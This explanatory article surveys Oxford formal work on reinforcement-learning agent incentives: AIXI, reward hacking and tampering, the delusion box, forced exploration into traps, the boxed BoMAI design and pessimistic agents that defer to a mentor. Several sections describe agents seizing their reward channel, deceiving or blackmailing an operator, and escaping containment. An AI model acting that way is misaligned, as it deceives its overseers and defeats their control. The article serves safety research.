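# Formal theories of agent incentives from Oxford engineering science and computer science

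## Reward-maximising agents and the Oxford researchers who studied them

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to get as much reward as possible. Since about 2020, researchers in the University of Oxford's departments of Engineering Science and Computer Science have tried to prove what such an agent has reason to do, given its objective and situation. They are mostly interested in whether a very capable agent would do the task that the reward stands for or pursue the reward in some other way.

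In Engineering Science, Michael K. Cohen and his co-authors have argued that an advanced agent would take control of its own reward, and have designed agents that assume the worst and defer to a human mentor. A group centred on Computer Science draws an agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects and uses it to work out the agent's incentives. Much of the underlying mathematics is older and comes from outside Oxford, chiefly from Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind who also co-wrote several of the papers.

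### Actions, rewards and value

At each step, an RL agent outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a dog that works out which actions lead to a treat. In chess, programmers can give the agent the exact rules of its environment. Cohen remarked in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that nobody has a program for the real world. An agent that acts there therefore has to learn what its actions do.

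*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) sets out the notation that later proofs use. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy takes the history and gives the next action, or probabilities over actions. A world-model takes the history and an action and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Cohen and Hutter drop the usual textbook RL assumption that only the present state of the environment matters for what comes next, because in a complex environment an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice.

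The value of a policy under a world-model is the reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying by (1 − γ) keeps the value in the same range.

Suppose a warehouse robot has γ = 0.9. If it sorts parcels, it gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, and the value of sorting is 0.5. If it repairs a broken conveyor, it gets nothing for five steps and then 1 at every step after that. The value of repairing is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so repairing is the better policy. With γ = 0.8, the value of repairing is only 0.8⁵, about 0.33, and the robot should keep sorting. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Cohen calls such an agent myopic.

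### Many hypotheses at once

That calculation assumed that the repair works. A Bayesian agent, the kind all these proofs concern, instead starts with a set of world-models and gives each a prior weight, the initial probability that the model is true. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The weighted average of all the models is called the Bayesian mixture, and the agent uses it to plan.

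Suppose the robot has two world-models with a weight of 0.5 each. In one the repair works; in the other it never does, and repairing brings no reward at all. While the robot sorts, a diagnostic light flashes. The first model gave that flash a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so the weights move to 0.75 and 0.25. A second flash moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values under the two models:

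| Policy | Before any flash | After one flash | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair, and never give up | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Repair, but return to sorting if the sixth step brings no reward | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

After one flash, the stubborn repair still has a lower expected reward than sorting, but the repair with a way back now has a higher one. The robot experiments because a failure wastes only six steps and the benefit of a success is permanent, not because anyone programmed it to experiment. How much an agent should experiment and what happens when a failure is irreversible are both important questions in the Oxford work.

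The proofs allow any countable set of world-models, meaning a set, possibly infinite, whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Every model in such a set can have a weight above zero while the weights sum to 1. The set of all possible computer programs is countable, so the agent can consider every hypothesis that a program could express. The proofs also require the true environment to be in the set. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), warn that Bayesian agents typically work well only under that condition. The usual way to meet it is to use a very large set.

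An infinite list needs a rule for the prior weights. The standard rule, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, favours short programs by giving a program of length n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Evidence can quickly make up the difference. If the short program gives every observation a probability of one half and the long one predicts each of them with certainty, the two have equal weight after ten observations.

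### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter combined these pieces into an idealised agent called AIXI. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, and its prior favours short programs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats the definition of AIXI's policy as the optimal policy in the mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, although AIXI does not collect the most in every environment.

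No computer can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Programmers have built approximations, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing computing power for each modest improvement.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) explains why safety researchers might study an agent that cannot exist. Nobody can prove anything about "future AI", the thing people worry about, because it is an informal idea, but a well-defined algorithm can stand in for it, even if running that algorithm would take far too much computation. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a related reason in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Only uncomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful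 for studying the limits of computable ones. An ideal agent also makes diagnosis easier. If AIXI behaves badly in some situation, the fault must lie in the objective, the prior or the situation, because AIXI has no shortage of computing power.

The step from AIXI to a real system is much less certain. Theorems about AIXI show what an agent will do if it picks its actions by expected long-run reward over such a broad set of hypotheses. Whether a neural network trained by RL comes to pick its actions that way is an empirical question. Safety proofs have a similar limitation, because an approximation that uses less compute may not be careful even if the ideal agent provably is. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Orseau, grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide the design of an engine.

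The theory also has internal problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how Leike, Hutter and Orseau showed that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour. This refuted an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Adding deliberate exploration helps, but it has a drawback that Cohen and Hutter later calculated.

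The other difficulty, which bears directly on reward, is that AIXI cannot represent itself as a machine that somebody might switch off or rewire. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so none of those worlds contains it. It can still represent the cables, cameras and computers that deliver its reward, because they are ordinary parts of a computable environment, and this is enough to cause the problem described next.

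### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward comes from a camera and a program that counts sorted parcels. The robot might carry one parcel past the camera again and again. This is reward hacking, because the robot gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, even though the camera and program work as built. The robot might also rewrite the program or hold a picture of a full shelf in front of the lens. Both are examples of reward tampering, a type of reward hacking in which the robot interferes with the process that produces the reward.

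Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew this distinction and divided tampering into two kinds. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, as when the robot rewrites the counter. It can also tamper with the information that program receives, as with the picture of the shelf. Their examples include a real bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. A better-written reward function may stop the robot from parading one parcel past the camera, but it does nothing against a robot that can replace the function, so the two problems need different remedies in practice.

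An older name for tampering, wireheading, comes from neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported on rats with electrodes in what was later called the brain's pleasure centre. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that delivered the current and even forgot to eat and sleep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a similar worry about AIXI. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it to do what they wanted.

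Ring and Orseau modelled this worry by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any incoming observation, including reward, with one of its own choosing. Let p be the probability the agent gives to such a box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since the box, if it exists, delivers the full reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9. Raising r delays the switch, but for any r below 1, an agent that is sufficiently confident the box exists will use it.

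They compared four kinds of agent. The reward-maximiser uses the delusion box, and so does an agent that seeks a goal defined on its observations. An agent rewarded for predicting its inputs also uses the box, since faked inputs are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from faked inputs about the world behind them. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. At least in the simplified case they worked through, the reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaved just like an agent whose only purpose is to survive, because it already had the maximum reward and could only lose it.

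Ring and Orseau acknowledged that these were mostly "statements" with "arguments", not theorems. They also made the large assumption that the agent had explored enough to become as sure of the box as the argument required. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) later tried to explain why a capable agent would form such a hypothesis in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's objective on its model of the world instead of on its inputs, so that the agent would gain nothing by faking them. Hibbard acknowledged that the model has to be accurate, but he thought an agent with a bad model would have simpler and worse problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues objected that Hibbard had shown the method to work only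 in specific cases. They made a similar complaint about much of the earlier literature, where it was often unclear what safety property a proposal delivered and under which assumptions, and the Oxford papers try to state both.

### The researchers

Cohen did a doctorate in Engineering Science under Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning who is credited as Michael A. Osborne on the 2022 paper. Cohen then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists him as a research fellow supervised by Stuart Russell. ELLIS Oxford's profile *Maike Osborne* also lists Osborne as co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and director of Oxford's centre for doctoral training in autonomous intelligent machines and systems (AIMS). Osborne has since founded a Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford, which asks "how much can really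 be known about an AI system", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's profile *Maike Osborne*.

A different group worked on causal diagrams. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) is by Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Ryan Carey, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge, all then at Oxford, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind. Fox did his doctorate in Computer Science at the AIMS centre, supervised by Everitt, Wooldridge and Abate. He later became research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI and now leads the AI Safety Science programme at the funding body Schmidt Sciences, according to its profile *James Fox*.

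The two groups had close ties. Hutter wrote with Cohen and with Everitt, who listed the Australian National University as a second affiliation on the reward-tampering paper. Everitt and colleagues thank Cohen and Carey for comments, and Cohen and Hutter thank Carey, Hammond and Osborne. Cohen and Hutter received funding from the Australian Research Council and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on large-scale risks to humanity. Cohen listed the institute, which closed in 2024, as a second affiliation in 2020.

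## Why an agent that explores everything is dangerous, and a boxed design (2019–2021)

The warehouse robot that tried to repair the conveyor risked only six wasted steps. The calculation changes if failure could wreck the robot. A trap is a state from which an agent cannot recover. Much of RL theory rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and studied agents guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in any environment. They proved that, under one mild condition, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

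### Asymptotic optimality

An agent's gap at each step is the difference between the value of the best possible policy from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows mistakes that become ever rarer. For example, if one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only needs the share of its pulls that go to the better lever to approach 1.

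Because the comparison is "from the same history", the definition measures an agent in a trap against the best policy available inside that trap. If nothing the agent does can help, every policy is optimal, so a ruined agent can still satisfy the guarantee.

Only a few known agents meet either standard. One is Inq, built by Cohen, Catt and Hutter. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes how Inq explores more readily when it expects to learn more, and how this curiosity distracts it from reward. Inq and the first draft of the boxed agent described below date from early 2019, before Cohen's doctorate at Oxford. The exploration theorem came later and shows the danger of a guarantee like Inq's.

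### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose the robot passes the edge of a loading dock every day. Driving along the edge at full speed carries a 1% chance of a fatal fall. The robot has done it three times, gained nothing, and given it up for good. It now earns 0.5 per step by sorting parcels.

A second warehouse could behave exactly like the first until the robot's fourth full-speed run, after which every reward is 1 forever. If a program can simulate the first warehouse, a slightly longer program with a counter can simulate the second, so the guarantee has to cover both. If the robot never makes a fourth run, it cannot tell the two apart and keeps earning 0.5 in either. But in the second warehouse, the best policy at the edge is worth 1. This gap of 0.5 returns every day and never shrinks, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal. A robot with this property must make the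 fourth run and, by the same argument, a fifth, and so on without end.

The proof extends this to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent must carry out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, then it is infinitely often one step from completing the plan, and the same argument applies to the last step. The result, which Cohen and colleagues call the "Try Everything" lemma, covers any computable plan of finite length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

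If each run carries a 1% risk of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500, and the chance approaches zero as the runs continue.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Under the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they compare this to mental hospitals taking pens away from patients. This is an interpretation, not part of the proof. A robot behind a fence it can never cross would also count as incapacitated, though its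 owner might be satisfied with it. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since it covers only situations that recur at a positive long-run rate.

The mild condition, called "No Heaven", is that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. If it did, an agent that found such reward would have no reason to keep looking. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq and the two best-known weakly optimal agents try everything even when the condition fails.

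The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply to agents that explore less, such as AIXI. A simplified Bayesian agent in the paper shows how exploration can stop. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to the switch never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the switch will never happen rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never explores again. It may miss large rewards, but it also avoids any traps it has not yet met.

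Readers of the forum thread *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why the lesson was not simply to use Bayesian agents. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayesian is not enough to predict how much it will explore. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the same point about AIXI in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*: it may avoid traps or fall into them, depending on its prior.

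Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection has some merit, because the proof relies on far-fetched environments like the second warehouse, and a guarantee restricted to plausible environments might not need the fourth run. The theorem is best read as a reason not to require asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, rather than as a forecast about any particular robot.

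### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen's advice in the thread was to leave exploration to a person or some other trusted entity. The paper's version of this is an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. It defers with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. It measures learning by the KL divergence between its beliefs after the mentor acts and its beliefs before, which is how far the first probability distribution departs from the second. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's if its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

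Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, the two weakly optimal agents and the mentor itself, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. This is a fair illustration, but the mentor had exactly the knowledge that mattered. The guarantee also covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The pessimistic agent in the next section is an attempt to address this problem.

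### The sealed room

A careful explorer may still want to tamper with its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter addressed this problem in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the journal version of the 2020 conference paper on "unambitious" AI. Their agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and each of its remaining steps counts as a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

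Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 60. At step 20, BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave, seize the company's servers and set all future rewards to 1. The episode would then end with a total of 12, and the rewards of 1 would all arrive in later episodes, which BoMAI does not count. A far-sighted agent would count those rewards and prefer the plan. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are fixed, so it has no use for power there.

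A human mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for whole episodes of exploration. The probability of this is a constant η times the information that BoMAI expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. If that probability is p, BoMAI expects to learn at least p²/η per episode. Since the total to be learned is finite, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite too:

expected sum of p² ≤ η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true environment × prior weight of the mentor's true policy)

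The entropy measures the agent's initial uncertainty. The bound shows that the mentor's share of the work shrinks toward zero, but it can be very loose. If η times the entropy is 10 and each prior weight is one in a million, the right-hand side is ten trillion, so the mentor could run the first ten trillion episodes without violating the bound.

Cohen and colleagues prove in their performance theorem that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's. They call this human-level intelligence. They also expect the agent to be vastly superhuman, because it would learn far more from its observations than people do, but they present this as speculation.

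### Rewards stored in silicon

The argument so far has a gap that Cohen took months to notice. Rewards are stored in computer memory, which can be changed later. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. These two world-models make identical predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the cell, so BoMAI cannot tell from experience which is correct. If it believed the second, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that rewrites the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram of an agent's true situation, however reassuring, does not settle how the agent will behave, because the agent plans with the model it has learned.

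The remedy is a penalty on memory. Each world-model is a program with a limited workspace for predicting what happens during an episode and an unlimited one for use between episodes. Each extra cell of the limited workspace multiplies the model's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model can save space by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and updating it afterwards, and BoMAI has no reason to influence a world that its model treats as frozen. A model in which the outside world affects the current episode's reward has to track that world as well as the room. If this takes 20 more cells and β is 0.5, the model starts with about a millionth of the other model's weight, and that ratio never changes because the two models predict the same observations.

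In the safety theorem, a world-model is benign if the reward it describes does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during that episode. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models, and continues to do so, approaches 1. But lowering β also lowers the prior weight of a true environment that needs a lot of memory, which loosens the bound on the mentor's work.

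### Testing the assumptions

The safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. To look for evidence, Cohen and colleagues took ten small control tasks from a public leaderboard and compared the size of each task with the width of the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Width tended to rise with size, from 8 units on a task with 3 variables to 1,600 on one with 24, though another task with 24 variables needed only 400. They found no data on the case the assumption concerns, in which one environment contains another. The comparison supports little more than the claim they made for it, that the assumption is testable.

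The room has to keep information in, and its design is extravagant. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, concrete, a second near-vacuum, more concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job safer than a coal miner's. They assume information can travel only as matter, vibrations in matter, light or gravitational waves. They leave one engineering problem unsolved: how to stop vibrations from escaping through the solid support that holds up the glass box.

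The operator is more vulnerable than the box. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues argue that people could discover the deception and adjust the set-up, since the agent would not be seeking power in the meantime. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside the box unless it gets a high reward, and reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that the operator still has sound judgement after a long conversation with a superhuman persuader. Under the theorem, BoMAI has no reason to change the outside world, but a manipulated operator could still do damage there as a side effect.

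### Criticism and replies

Cohen posted the 2019 draft on a forum as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and awarded $365 in prizes for criticism. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI would still say no, because the operator would leave the room after a yes and the rewards would end. Cohen conceded that the design works only for tasks that the operator can judge without leaving. Dai also objected to calling the agent as a whole "benign", and the later title uses "unambitious".

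The largest prize, $120, went to Dai, who pointed out that a short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants predict BoMAI's observations accurately and could later change their predictions for their own purposes. Cohen replaced the prior in the published version. The new prior may not remove the problem, because it does not penalize memory used between episodes, when the simulated universe could run. If such a model needed no more memory during episodes than the true model, the Space Requirements Assumption would be false.

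The 2019 draft used a different safeguard against memory tampering, which Cohen later replaced with the memory penalty. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a result about the limit did not need the earlier safeguard, because BoMAI could act on a plan to corrupt memory only finitely often. Each time it did, the false model would make a wrong prediction and lose weight. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not require dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano remained unconvinced, because other features of the world could cause the same trouble as memory. Cohen suspects that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole life, since it would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough to plan anything outside. Nobody has proved this, and one successful plan before the limit could be enough to cause harm.

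Christiano also expected people with such a cautious adviser to fall behind those whose AI gave "actually good answers" instead of answers that look good. The journal paper suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. Christiano doubted that the design would be worth the computation it needs, since BoMAI searches every possible sequence of actions in an episode and each extra step multiplies the work. Cohen agreed that a practical version would need a more efficient search, and that researchers would have to check whether it was still safe. DeepMind researchers tested a related form of myopic training in 2025, without the sealed room.

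## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor (2020)

At the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory, Cohen and Hutter presented an agent that defers to a mentor, as Mentee does, but plans more cautiously. It judges each policy by the worst result that any of its plausible world-models predicts. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent, if pessimistic enough, will probably never take the action that makes a given event happen for the first time, even if its designers don't know how to describe the event.

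### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent sorts its world-models by weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It ignores the rest. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value under any of the collected models, and the agent follows the policy whose pessimistic value is highest. If M is the collected set, ν a world-model in it and V the value of policy π under ν, the agent picks the π that achieves

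max over π of ( min over ν in M of V(π, ν) )

For example, an agent might have four world-models and β = 0.9. If the first three have a combined weight of 0.95, the agent collects those and ignores the fourth.

| | Weight | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second model | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fourth model (ignored) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
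| Weighted average of all four | | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Worst case among the first three | | 0 | 0.60 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent picks the bold plan. The pessimistic agent picks the cautious one, because the bold plan earns nothing under a model that it cannot yet dismiss. Once a model is in the set, its exact weight makes no difference. With β = 0.8, the set would contain only the first two models, and the agent would pick the bold plan. It would also do so at β = 0.9 if the bold plan earned nothing under the fourth model instead of the third, despite the 5% chance of that outcome.

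The warehouse robot with the broken conveyor shows how evidence overcomes pessimism. Each flash of its diagnostic light triples the odds that a repair would work. An ordinary Bayesian robot starts the repair after one flash. A robot with β = 0.95 keeps sorting because it plans for the worst case, in which the repair is hopeless and even an attempt abandoned after six steps is worth only 0.27, against 0.5 for sorting. After the third flash, the odds are 27 to 1 and the model in which the repair works has more than 95% of the weight by itself, so the robot starts the repair. With β = 0.99, it would wait for the fifth flash.

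Worst-case planning in RL dates to the 1990s, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Chris Gaskett that its extreme form does more harm than good. Later methods considered only the worst case within some margin of error around a roughly known environment. But knowing an environment that well everywhere requires having already observed every kind of failure in it. The closest predecessor is an optimistic agent that Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2015, which assumes the best case so that it will explore. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the new agent needs a mentor to show it what is safe.

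### When the agent asks for help

At each step, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose the action. It draws one world-model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and in the same way draws one mentor-model, which is a hypothesis about the mentor's policy. It then compares three numbers:

- X, the value of the sampled mentor-model's policy in the sampled world-model
- Y, the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy
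- Z, positive random noise, for example a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 2

The agent defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

In the example above, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would carry out the bold plan. Nine times in ten, it draws a world-model in which that plan is worth 0.9. The noise is below the difference of 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the agent defers on about 13.5% of steps. If the mentor carries out the plan and the disaster that the third model predicts does not happen, that model loses its weight. The first two then together have 94% of the weight, and the agent starts to follow the bold plan itself.

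The zero condition holds when every policy has some collected model in which it yields no further reward. A very pessimistic agent may well start this way, only watching its mentor. To make sure that this phase ends, the designers have to keep every actual reward above some small positive number, so that each one is evidence against the models that predict zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the condition then arises only finitely often. Cohen notes in a forum post on the paper that if the designers forgot this requirement, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

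### Matching the mentor

The performance results assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment and its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy. Under these assumptions, the agent's own policy is, with probability 1, at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit. As with asymptotic optimality, a ruined agent could satisfy this, so only the safety theorem gives reason to expect that the agent has not ruined itself.

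The proof begins with a lemma that all the collected models eventually make correct predictions about the policy the agent actually follows, because any model whose predictions about the future don't converge to the true model's loses its weight. The collected models may still be wrong about things the agent never does, including what would happen if it acted like the mentor.

Suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by some fixed margin infinitely often. The noise would sometimes fall below the margin, so the agent would keep handing over control, and all its collected models would come to predict what the mentor's next action leads to. If the advantage came from that action, its pessimistic value would be high and the agent would already be copying it. The advantage must therefore come from what the mentor does later. The same reasoning applies to the mentor's second action,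 then the third, so the advantage must lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, rewards that begin 34 steps away are worth less than 0.03 in total. The advantage would eventually have to be smaller than the fixed margin, so the mentor cannot keep outperforming the agent by that margin.

It follows that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but the agent may never stop needing the mentor entirely. For example, if the probability of deferring at step t were 1/t, the expected number of queries would be about 14 in the first million steps and would grow without limit after that.

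These results come with no time bounds. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, and traps make the usual kind impossible. The wait could be extremely long because, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, an agent's confidence in a statement about all its future rewards can grow more slowly than any computable function under the standard prior over programs. Their own simpler agent from 2026 comes with a rate of convergence, unlike the 2020 agent.

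### Events without precedent

The safety theorem, in contrast, applies from the agent's first step onward. An event is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history enters that set. "The robot has driven off the loading dock" counts as an event if a program could determine whether it is true from the robot's actions, observations and rewards. Cohen's example in the forum post is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

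Let E be an event that a program can detect fast enough. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

the following is true at every step: if E has never happened, the agent's next action will not make it happen, unless the mentor chooses that action. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on how hard the event is to describe. As β approaches 1, so does the bound.

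The proof uses a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, and from then on gives zero reward. A program for this second environment consists of the program for the true environment plus a detector for E. The set of world-models contains every program within certain limits on time and memory, so it automatically includes this one if the detector can run at every step within those limits, and nobody has to write down a definition of E.

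While E has not happened, the true model and the twin make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio between their weights. That ratio is c_E, so the product in the bound is the twin's prior weight. Bad luck can lower the true model's weight, and the twin's weight falls with it. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, so a fall to one hundredth has a probability of at most 1%. The ignored models have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so any model heavier than that must be in the collected set. Barring a large, unlikely fall in the true model's weight, the designers can therefore keep the twin in the set until E happens by setting β high enough.

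Once the twin is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor takes over. The agent does not cause E in either case.

Two consequences follow. First, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that a program can recognise such actions efficiently enough. This rules out few actions when the mentor is human, because a human might press almost any button by mistake and few actions have a probability of exactly zero. Second, the agent has no reason to bring E about as a means to something else, because no plan that passes through E has any pessimistic value after that point.

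### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and the detector adds 10 bits to the program, so c_E is 1/1,024. The twin's prior weight is then about 0.00001. Keeping the probability of failure at or below 1% requires 1 − β to be a hundredth of that weight, or about 0.0000001. The agent must plan for every world-model that has more than one chance in ten million of being true.

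| Prior weight of the true environment | Extra bits to detect the event | 1 − β for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The last row is the most realistic of the four, but it is still far too generous, because it assumes that a program of about 100 bits can describe the world. Cohen and Hutter's answer to this part of the problem is to let the mentor choose all the actions for a long initial period. The weights at the end of that period can serve as the new prior, and the true environment's weight may by then be quite large. This could move the agent from the last row to the first. It doesn't help with c_E, because no amount of safe experience can distinguish the twin from the true environment, so a harm that takes 100 bits to describe remains hard to guard against however long the initial period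 lasts.

In the proof, the guarantee can fail only if the true model's weight falls by a large amount, and this condition is the same for every event. The 1% therefore covers all events with a c_E of at least 1/1,024 together, so the designers do not have to add up a separate 1% for each.

It is less clear whether an agent this pessimistic would be useful. Cohen and Hutter expect it to do better than a human mentor. As a rule of thumb, they say, an agent with β = 0.99 will act on any regularity that it is 99% sure of. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That seems plausible, but the argument concerns 99% pessimism, and even the modest example above requires 99.99999%. People have presumably overlooked far fewer patterns that an agent could be that sure of. Cohen conceded in the forum post that an agent pessimistic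 enough for people to be confident of its safety "might never learn to be particularly superhuman".

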